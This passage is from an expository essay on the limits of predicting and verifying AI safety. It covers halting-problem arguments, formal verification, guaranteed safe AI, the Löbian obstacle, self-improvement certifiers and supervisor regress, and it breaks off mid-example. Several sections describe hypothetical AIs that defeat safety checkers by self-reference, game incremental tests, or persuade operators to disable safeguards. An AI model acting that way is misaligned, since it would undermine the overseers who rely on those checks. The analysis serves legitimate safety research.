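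Other measures of progress have changed pace at different times. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared how well several curves predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures. The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the speed of progress roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025.

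The 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss did not appear in two broader indexes of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

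This illustrates why Yampolskiy and Brcic class unpredictability as a problem of induction. Until early 2026, the same data fitted both a trend that would continue at the same rate and one that was about to change. None of this confirms Yampolskiy's proof, which is about the decisions of a single system, not the pace of an industry.

Developers can depend less on forecasts if they act on measurements. Pachocki proposed that AI companies set limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit could work even if nobody foresaw when a model would reach it, provided the limit tracked the dangerous abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a cap on pretraining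 would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

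## Whether a fixed system can be verified as safe

Overseers who cannot foresee everything an AI will do might still hope to prove that it will never cause harm. The designers of a pocket calculator, for example, can prove that it adds correctly without knowing which sums people will enter. Yampolskiy claims that advanced AI is unverifiable, meaning that no such proof can give certainty about an arbitrary advanced AI. The simplest case is an AI whose code and weights never change, and the best-known argument about it starts from a theorem from the 1930s.

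### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten soon stops. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and stops only if it finds one, will run forever because the theorem is true, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that. Watching the program could not have shown that it would never stop, since a program that has run for a century might still stop later.

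The halting problem is to find one method that can take any program and any input and tell whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Halts always gives the right answer.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, that takes the code of any program and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops at once.
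3. Give Contrary its own code. If Halts answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Halts answers that it will run forever, it stops.
4. Halts is wrong either way, which contradicts step 1.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A faster computer would not help, because proofs of undecidability do not depend on a computer's speed.

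The same trick works against a safety checker. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that runs the checker on its own code. The AI misbehaves if the checker classifies it as aligned and behaves well if the checker classifies it as misaligned, so any checker will be wrong about an AI that uses it this way.

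In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. He proved that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, and these are easy to answer. The theorem applies to safety because safety depends on behaviour.

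### A program that does harm only if another one stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used these ideas to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence. They imagine a checker called Harm, which takes a program and its input and tells whether running the program would harm people. For a superintelligence, the input is the state of the world. They then describe a toy program with two instructions:

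```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm humans
```

T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself. The proof has four steps:

1. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and harms people.
2. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the second instruction and harms nobody.
3. A checker that could always tell whether HaltHarm does harm could therefore always tell whether T stops.
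4. T and I can be any program and any input, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem has much the same proof, with some other behaviour in place of harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from the toy program to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one of its operations harms people. They infer that no algorithm can decide correctly in every case whether to let it act.

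Alfonseca and colleagues reach a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. They accept that an approximate checker could have an error rate as small as desired, but not zero. They point out that nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app will not set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle this. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* accepts their proof but still recommends formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, as one imperfect safeguard among several.

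### All programs or one program

The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. It accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only a method that works for all programs. Engineers want to know whether a particular program is safe. For example, anyone can see what a program will do if it prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

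Strictly speaking, undecidability cannot apply to a single program with a single input. The answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" must be right. Knowing which requires a proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, whatever axioms people choose, there will be harmless programs that nobody can prove harmless from those axioms. But an engineer can avoid such programs by designing the system with a proof in mind from the start.

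CSER also challenges the assumed link between the toy program and a superintelligence. An AI that can run any program need not do so, and its makers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also work through any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones. Even an AI that did run arbitrary programs could be safe if it kept them away from anything dangerous. A web browser, for example, runs strangers' code inside a compartment that is meant to have no access to the user's files. If the compartment is secure, the files are safe whether or not the code ever stops. The question about HaltHarm is undecidable because the program has a harmful instruction directly after an arbitrary program.

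Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such questions are with the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer for programs with five internal states. The best candidate wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the candidate was the busy beaver, and a computer checked the proof. People solved this case even though the general problem is undecidable.

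### A kernel with a proof

The standard example of a proof about real software is the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central program that manages a computer's memory and controls what other programs may do. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what their specification allows. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years. It covers every possible sequence of requests from other programs, which testing could not do. The team kept the kernel small and designed it so that they could reason about it.

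Later proofs showed that seL4 also enforces access rights. A program running on it cannot alter memory without permission, however complicated the program is and whether or not it ever stops. People can therefore prove something useful about a system that contains a part they don't understand, if a simpler part limits what the other can do.

These proofs assume that the hardware works as the team modelled it. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors let one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing, so they were still correct but did not rule out such leaks.

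Yampolskiy quotes Klein as saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system designed to behave in truly unexpected ways. This is a fair objection to a proof about everything an AI does, but it is less convincing against a proof that the AI stays within certain limits, since Klein's kernel enforces such limits on programs his team has never seen.

A more serious difficulty for CSER's reply is that developers train modern AI models rather than writing them line by line, and training selects the weights for good performance, not for ease of proof. A trained network is one particular program, so the theorems do not rule out a proof that it is safe. But nobody designed the network to be provably safe, and even if it is safe, there may be no short explanation of why.

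### Checkers that reject some safe systems

Engineers can work around Rice's theorem by accepting a sound but incomplete verifier, which never approves an unsafe system but rejects some safe ones. A crude example would approve a program only if its code contained no harmful operation and no means of creating new code. It would not need to solve the halting problem, but it would reject HaltHarm every time, even when T never stops and HaltHarm is harmless. Better checkers reject fewer safe programs, but Rice's theorem implies that any sound checker that always gives an answer will still reject some.

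*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents a trilemma in which no verifier for highly expressive AI can be sound, complete and tractable. A verifier is sound if it approves only safe systems, complete if it approves every safe system, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Computer scientists who verify software usually give up completeness, so the trilemma describes a tradeoff in verification more than it rules verification out.

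Proof-carrying code is one arrangement that accepts this limitation. The supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the user runs a simple checker on the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the user does not need to be as clever as the supplier. People could require an AI to submit such a proof before each action. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the AI would then be unable to take safe actions whose proofs were too long or complex for the checker. That might be acceptable for an AI that controls a power station, where doing nothing new is often safe, but it would be a greater drawback for one built to find original solutions to hard problems.

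### Machines guaranteed to halt

Melo and colleagues think developers should build provable AI models instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Developers could start with a few components that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This would let them construct infinitely many systems with the same guarantee. Melo and colleagues emphasize one guarantee most, that the AI always stops.

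A basic neural network is already guaranteed to stop, because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. An AI agent may never stop, since it can keep acting and responding to the results. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the AI a goal that includes a penalty for continuing, which grows until it exceeds any possible reward.

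Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to decide whether it is safe. For example, a program could receive a number n, run another program T for n steps and do harm if T has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it does harm for some n if and only if T eventually stops, so deciding whether it is safe for every n is as hard as the halting problem. If inputs also have a fixed length, a checker can decide the question by trying them all. But an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and with only 300 bits, fewer than 40 letters of ordinary text, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

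Melo and colleagues therefore offer a less demanding method. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with one known to pass. The final output will always pass the judge's check, without anyone having to analyse the network. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. A judge that checked outputs one at a time could also miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look harmless.

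Gumbau Mezquita makes a different argument against the proposal, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a basic logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any program, a logician can write a statement that describes a complete run: the initial contents of the memory, the rule for each step and a last step at which the program stops. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the program stops. The negation of the statement is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if the program never stops, so an algorithm that could decide this would solve the halting problem.

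Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines does not remove undecidability. People can check one finite machine by exhaustive search, but no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite machines. This is correct, but it barely weakens Melo and colleagues' proposal as long as the system is fixed, because its makers need a guarantee only for the machine they build. CSER's reply also applies here, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all statements but still allows a particular statement to be proved. For example, a programmer can prove by induction that a sorting program works on lists of every finite length, even though there are infinitely many lengths. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI that modifies itself might turn into any of these machines, but that argument does not apply to a fixed system.

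The limits on computing time are a greater practical obstacle. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has a finite number of positions, but at about 10⁴⁴, too many for any computer to examine. He argues that checking even one fixed finite system can be impractically slow in the worst case, on the widely held assumption that the complexity classes P and PSPACE are different. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking an AI's safety is coNP-complete, which would mean that there is probably no fast general method for doing it. Both results concern the hardest cases, and verification tools often succeed on easier ones by exploiting a system's structure.

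Verification has mostly succeeded on small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex method to prove properties of networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network had about 300 neurons, roughly a thousandth of the number the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token.

### Who checks the checker

A faulty checking program can also accept an invalid proof. This leads to Yampolskiy's regress, in which every verifier needs another verifier. A checker is itself software, and he cites estimates that software contains between 2.3 and 50 errors per thousand lines. A checker can't safely be used to verify itself, because an error could cause it to approve its own faulty code.

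The regress of verifiers rules out complete certainty, but very little doubt may remain if several good checkers examine the same proof and do not share a flaw. Yampolskiy also argues that AI is unverifiable because an AI can act as a verifier, and verifiers are unverifiable. But this shows only that we can be no more certain about an AI than about a mathematical proof. Most people would accept that level of certainty for a superintelligence.

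Mathematicians limit the problem by making the final checker small. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small core program checks every logical step. People have to trust the core program, but not whoever wrote the proof. They can therefore use proofs from an untrusted AI, unless it finds and exploits an error in the core.

AI has recently made proofs of this kind far easier to produce. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In a November 2024 discussion about Lean (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one participant thought it would be hopeless for people to convert the proof into Lean but suggested it as a challenge for AI. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the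 company's staff, directing dozens of AI agents, completed the conversion in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines.

The Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups contains too much code for anyone to read carefully, but nobody has to, because Lean checked every step. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the work also exposed a mistake in one published argument that human readers had missed, and that the team had to prove that part another way.

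Progress was faster than even people working on the same theorem expected. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes an AI system built by a team based largely at Tsinghua University. An earlier group of 15 people had spent six years converting one major theorem from the classification into computer-checked form. The new system converted that theorem and three others in about seven months. In early September, one of the researchers said that a computer-checked version of the complete classification was still a very long way off. Axiom released one less than eight weeks later. In November, the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a conversion of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

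If AI can do the same for software, verifying a program like seL4 may soon take much less work than the 20 person-years it originally required. Engineers could then prove properties of much larger programs, though they would still have to decide which properties to prove.

### From mathematics to the physical world

The most ambitious plan for using such proofs is guaranteed safe AI. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set it out in 2024, building on earlier work by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof may instead show only that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

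Suppose an AI manages a water tank that overflows above 100 litres, and the specification is that the level never exceeds this limit. A simple device measures the level at regular intervals and, whenever it finds more than 95 litres, keeps the inlet closed until the next measurement. According to the world model, at most 5 litres can flow in between measurements. If a measurement shows 95 litres or less, the next can therefore show at most 100. If it shows more than 95, the inlet closes and the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts with no more than 100 litres will never overflow, whatever the AI does.

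This proof is as valid for a superintelligence as for a thermostat, because it does not depend on how the AI thinks. But it does depend on a world model that assumes certain events cannot happen. In a real tank, the inlet could rust open, rain could get in, or the AI could persuade a technician to disconnect the device. The proof would still be correct about the modeled tank, but it would not cover the real one.

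Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the tasks that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal proofs are about symbols, and that people lack the detailed models and measurements needed to extend strong guarantees to complex physical systems such as the human body. Sanjit Seshia, who later co-wrote the plan, and his colleagues had raised a similar difficulty in a paper that Yampolskiy quotes. They warned that designers may not even be able to list the features of the environment they need to model, and that a model broad enough to allow for everything might produce too many false alarms to be useful.

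Specifying what counts as harm is just as difficult. In the toy program of Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is a single labelled instruction. An AI that gives medical advice has no such instruction, and the same sentence might save one patient and kill another. A specification could ban particular outcomes, such as a dose above a certain limit, but its writers would have to think of each one in advance.

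Supporters of the plan can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that people can start with narrow tasks whose physics they understand well. This is reasonable for a water tank or a power grid. For an AI that talks to people, the model would have to cover how people might respond to anything the AI said, including arguments no human had thought of.

Axiom's agents had none of these problems. Mathematicians have an exact definition of a finite simple group, so everyone could agree on what the agents had to prove. The agents also had a written proof to follow, even if it needed repairs. No one has written a proof that a large neural network is safe, and for some networks the claim of safety would be false. Finally, a group has no physical surroundings that a proof could describe incorrectly.

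Uncertainty about the world model limits what even a perfect proof can guarantee. The chance of harm is at most the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, plus the chance of harm if the model is right. Suppose a proof shows that the second probability is at most one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof then guarantees only that the risk is at most about 1 percent. Better measurements of the real system might lower that figure.

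## Whether safety survives when a system changes itself

A proof that a controller will never let a water tank overflow applies only to the controller its designers analysed. If the controller rewrites its own code, the proof may no longer hold. Yampolskiy's worst case is an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own code, so his thesis depends heavily on whether safety can survive self-modification. Self-modification here means that an AI changes its own code, weights or goals, or builds a successor.

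Even a small risk from each change adds up. If every change had an independent 0.1 percent chance of making an AI unsafe, the AI would have only about a 37 percent chance of staying safe through 1,000 changes.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. If the successor is faster or cleverer, the AI cannot list everything the successor will do, so it has to approve the design on general grounds. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers approved the program in this way because they understood how it searched for moves.

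The natural argument for approving the successor has three steps:

1. The successor will act only if it can prove from the axioms that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the axioms prove to be safe is safe.
3. Everything the successor does will therefore be safe.

The AI cannot prove step 2 from its own axioms, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "the axioms prove P". For any axioms rich enough for arithmetic, Löb's theorem states:

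If the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P.

So the axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when they already prove P. One proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent set of such axioms can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose the axioms prove □P → P.
2. Add a new axiom, that P is false. The enlarged set proves that the original axioms do not prove P.
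3. If the original axioms do not prove P, adding "P is false" cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged set therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged set must be inconsistent. Since "P is false" contradicts the original axioms, they prove P.

Now let P be "opening this valve is safe", although opening it would flood a town. If the AI could prove step 2 for every action, it could also prove that opening the valve is safe, and its rule would allow it to do anything.

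Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. An AI can sometimes prove that a set of axioms weaker than its own is sound, so it could trust a successor that reasons from those axioms. But that successor could trust only a successor with even weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less. The obstacle blocks one way of justifying trust in a successor, but it does not imply that the successor is unsafe.

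### Partial ways around the obstacle

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and decide, have since found several partial solutions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two infinite sequences of agents where each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses these sequences and suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

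Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can make statements about themselves. It offers two alternatives that avoid the obstacle and still give a plausible account of how people know and believe things.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Building on this, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust in *Understanding Trust* as follows: an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They studied agents that always take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it does not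 know what its later selves will do.

The assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also judge the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the second assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by ε, the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. Full trust would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learned.

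These results concern an agent's motives for changing itself. An agent without such motives would keep bad goals as firmly as good ones, and it might still change itself by mistake. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the Löbian obstacle limits self-improvement but does not rule it out, and proposes replacing complete proof with approximate trust over a limited period.

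### Predicting whether the next version will be safe

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm could tell in advance if a change will preserve safety. He represents self-modification as a rule Φ, which takes a program's code x and returns the code of its next version, Φ(x). He then considers all programs for which:

x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe

He proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether this statement is true. He assumes that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, that it treats programs with the same behaviour alike, and that a program that never gives any output is unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ. Whether the statement is true then depends only on the program's behaviour, so the result follows from Rice's theorem.

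Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion that does not follow: even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can predict whether the next one will be. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. No program is safe after that change, so an algorithm that always predicted "unsafe" would be right about the next version of every program known to be safe. The hard part of the example is telling whether the current program is safe.

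But the stronger conclusion is true for some other modifications. Suppose a harmless program stores the code of another program, T, and its next version will run T and then do harm. The current version is safe, but the next is safe only if T never stops. No algorithm can determine, for every T, whether it stops.

CSER's reply to the argument about fixed systems applies here too, because a developer needs to know only whether a particular change to a particular system is safe. Some properties can also be proved to last in a system whose behaviour keeps changing, although Gumbau Mezquita argues that a lasting certificate is possible only once the behaviour has stopped changing. For example, if a program displays a number and makes it one larger each time it modifies itself, anyone can prove that it will only ever display a number. He would not call this program general AI, and he accepts that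 his theorem may not apply if an AI can make only a small, fixed set of changes. Such an AI would lose some of its ability to improve.

He also shows why repeated testing cannot guarantee safety. Suppose a verifier tests inputs 0 to 10 after the tenth modification, 0 to 11 after the eleventh, and so on. A system could pass every time while failing on every input not yet tested. This would fool only a verifier that checks nothing but the system's answers, since one that read the code might notice the trick. If the system does not pause after each change, it can also act before the verifier has finished.

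### AIs that supervise other AIs

Some safety researchers hope to use AI to supervise AI, for example by having two systems debate in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this only moves the problem to the supervisor. If the supervisor is much weaker than the system it watches, the system can misbehave in ways the supervisor can't detect. A supervisor strong enough to detect all misbehavior is itself a general AI, so somebody must verify that it will remain a good supervisor as it changes. If a third AI did this, a fourth would have to verify the third, and so on.

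His theorem about this regress assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. If developers froze the supervisor, his result about change would not apply to it, although the difficulties of verifying a fixed system would remain. A supervisor also doesn't have to see everything. A small program can check a long proof written by a much more capable AI, as in proof-carrying code. The regress is a stronger objection to plans in which the supervisor makes its own judgments and keeps learning.

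### A candidate that uses its judge

AI systems that write code can now propose changes to themselves, and other software often decides whether to accept them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked how reliable this software, which they call a certifier, could be. The certifier receives a current agent p and a proposed replacement q, and always reaches a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

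They proved that no certifier can be both for all programs. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that scores 0. The proof constructs a replacement q that works as follows:

1. q runs the certifier on the pair (p, q). By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own code in this way.
2. If the certifier accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement.
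3. If the certifier rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement.

The certifier is wrong in both cases. The same argument applies to any score that depends only on behaviour, including a safety score, provided some program scores higher than another.

No searcher can always succeed, even though its job looks easier. It receives a program that generates proposals and has to return an improvement if there is one. But the program might generate one candidate that is an improvement only if the searcher does not choose it, and otherwise only copies of the current agent. If the searcher chooses that candidate, it returns something useless, and if it does not, it misses the only improvement. Moser and colleagues formalised both theorems in Lean.

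Randomizing a certifier does not help if its chance of error must stay below one third for every pair, because an ordinary algorithm could try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. Hiding the certifier's code makes it harder to construct a candidate on which the certifier fails, but such a candidate still exists. The theorems do not cover a certifier that consults a person.

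Time limits remove this problem but leave another. A searcher can run a limited number of proposals for a limited time each and reliably find any that improve the time-limited score. The self-referential candidate fails because it would have to run the whole search, which exceeds its time limit. But suppose an agent can do ten tasks, all too slowly for the limit, and each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After five updates, without any cheating, the time-limited score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can do has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit.

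### Selection toward conditions that suit machines

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make an informal argument that does not depend on anyone deciding to change the AI. They imagine machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without people. Its parts and code will vary, and the variants whose effects help them survive and spread will become more common. Machines tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, and chips do not need oxygen. Landry and Ellen conclude that selection will gradually change the environment to suit machines until people cannot live in it, even if no AI has that goal. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

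Some researchers doubt that a built-in control system could keep a self-modifying AI safe. The control system would have to detect and correct harmful effects, but tracking every effect of one piece of code takes more code, which has effects of its own.

When Ellen presented the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that an aligned and sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee this outcome and choose a different course. The reader added that such an AI could protect its code so well that its copies would almost never become corrupted. Ellen answered that this assumes the AI can control its effects on the world, which is the point in dispute, and that error correction cannot provide that control.

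Ellen is right that an exact copy of a program can have new effects when its surroundings change. But a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking every molecule of air. The changes that Landry and Ellen fear, such as a loss of oxygen, would be large and easy to measure, so an AI that aimed to keep people alive could respond long before they became fatal. The reader's reply assumes that the AI is already aligned. It is also less convincing if many systems compete and those that spend resources on protecting people lose to those that don't.

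### Accepting only changes with a proof

A developer could accept a change to a system only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working system of this kind, a programming language whose programs can change how the language itself works. Each change to the rule for applying functions needs a proof, checked in Lean, that it extends the language without altering what already worked. The system accepted a change that lets a number be used as a function that multiplies, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. People or language models can propose the changes.

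The water tank shows what such a rule costs. Its cut-off closes the inlet above 95 litres, which leaves room for the 5 litres that can flow in between measurements. Suppose the AI that manages the tank proposes three changes:

- It rewrites its pumping schedule to save electricity but leaves the cut-off alone. The old proof still works, so the rule accepts the change.
- It removes the cut-off. The tank could then overflow, so the rule rejects the change.
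- It raises the cut-off to 97 litres whenever a neural network forecasts an inflow of 3 litres or less. If the forecasts are always right, the tank never exceeds 100 litres and can store more water. But nobody can prove that they are always right, and 97 + 5 is 102, so the rule rejects the change.

The third change might have been a good one, but giving it up lets the owners keep their guarantee through any number of accepted changes, as long as the checker and the model of the tank are correct. Unlike the 0.1 percent risk in the earlier calculation, the risk that either is wrong is not a new risk with each change, though an AI that kept searching for a flaw in them would have more chances to find one.

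The rule holds up well against the three formal arguments. The Löbian obstacle does not arise while one fixed checker is used for every version, because no version has to prove that the checker's axioms are sound. People accept the axioms for their own reasons, as mathematicians do. The obstacle returns if the AI is to replace the checker with an equally strong one. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out an algorithm that always gives the right answer, but the rule does not need one, because it allows no change without a proof. The rule is also compatible with Moser and colleagues' theorem, because it is sound but not complete. They show that any rule of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements, because an algorithm could list every improvement that a fixed checker would accept, but no algorithm can list every real one.

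Landry and Ellen's argument is harder to answer with the rule. An inlet valve that rusts open also changes the system, but nobody submits that change for approval. The rule covers such changes only if the model of the world allows for them and people keep that model up to date.

### Whether developers would accept the cost

A rule that allowed only changes proven to be safe would block almost every improvement to modern AI. Developers improve a large neural network mainly by training it, which can change billions of weights at once, and nobody can prove that the result is safe in any broad sense.

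Small losses also compound. Suppose two companies each find ten improvements a month, and each improvement makes their AI 1 percent better. A company that accepted them all would have an AI 3.3 times as good after a year. One that could prove only one in ten safe would have an AI 1.13 times as good. A company probably wouldn't accept that voluntarily while its rivals relied on tests. Moser and colleagues describe automated certifiers as common practice, but these are test suites, reward models and AI reviewers, none of which requires a proof. Regulators could impose the rule on everyone, and easier proofs would reduce the losses, but only for properties that somebody can state precisely.

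Developers might be more willing to apply the rule only to the safeguards around an AI, such as the code that limits its access to other computers or lets people shut it down. They could then keep training the network as they liked and would need a proof only when they changed a safeguard. Because most improvements would not touch the safeguards, a competitor would gain little by skipping the proofs. But the rule would then protect people only from harms that the safeguards can block. An AI could persuade its operators to do something dangerous without changing any of that code.

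## Whether one person's wishes can be stated or inferred

A proof about an AI can rule out only harms that somebody has stated precisely. Yampolskiy also holds that value specification, or stating what people want, can never be complete. People disagree about what they want, but stating even one person's wishes is hard.

### Orders in ordinary language

Howe and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems*, argue that natural language can never be free of ambiguity. An order can go wrong in several ways:

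- Sound: a self-driving car could hear "Drive me up to Oxridge" as "Drive me off a bridge".
- Grammar: "Eliminate the target with a bomb" could mean bombing the target or eliminating the target who is carrying a bomb.
- Meaning: "dust" can mean removing fine particles or adding them. If a baker told a kitchen robot to dust the table, it could wipe the table or cover it with flour.
- Context: "Sure, book the most expensive hotel" could be permission or a sarcastic refusal.

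A current language model would usually get these right if it knew the situation, as a person would. But Howe and Yampolskiy also offer a proof that does not depend on how good the listener is. They treat a conversation as a chain with two states, clear and ambiguous. Each new utterance either keeps the conversation in its present state or moves it to the other, and they assume that every such step has a fixed probability above zero. If a clear conversation has probability β of staying clear at each utterance, the chance that it stays clear for n utterances is

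βⁿ

With β at 0.99, the chance that no utterance is ambiguous is about 37 percent for 100 utterances and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. In an endless conversation it falls to zero, so ambiguity is certain to appear eventually.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Howe and Yampolskiy accept that any finite conversation might contain no ambiguity. The result also depends on the fixed probabilities. If speakers took more care with each utterance, so that the risk of ambiguity fell from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16 and so on, they would have about a 58 percent chance of never being ambiguous, even if they talked forever. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list the result as proved only "under strict assumptions".

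The same chain implies that an ambiguous conversation is certain to become clear again. If each attempt to clarify had an even chance of success, clarification would take two attempts on average. An AI can safely receive an ambiguous order if somebody clarifies it before the AI acts.

In his paper on controllability, Yampolskiy uses ambiguity mainly as a reason to reject explicit control, in which an AI obeys orders literally. He thinks an AI should act more like an ideal advisor, which would not depend on direct orders. But an advisor needs another way to find out what the person wants.

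### Wishes inferred from behaviour

One way to infer a person's wishes is to watch what they do and work out which goals would explain it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But people often act against their own goals, so the AI has to work out their mistakes as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both the goals and the mistakes.

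They describe a person using two parts. The reward function R gives a score to each thing the person might do, according to how much they want it. The planner p turns those scores into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the person's behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The AI can observe only π. Whatever R is, some planner fits, because a planner could ignore R and produce π regardless.

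Suppose that Ana can have salad (A) or cake (B) every evening, and she always eats the cake. At least three descriptions fit:

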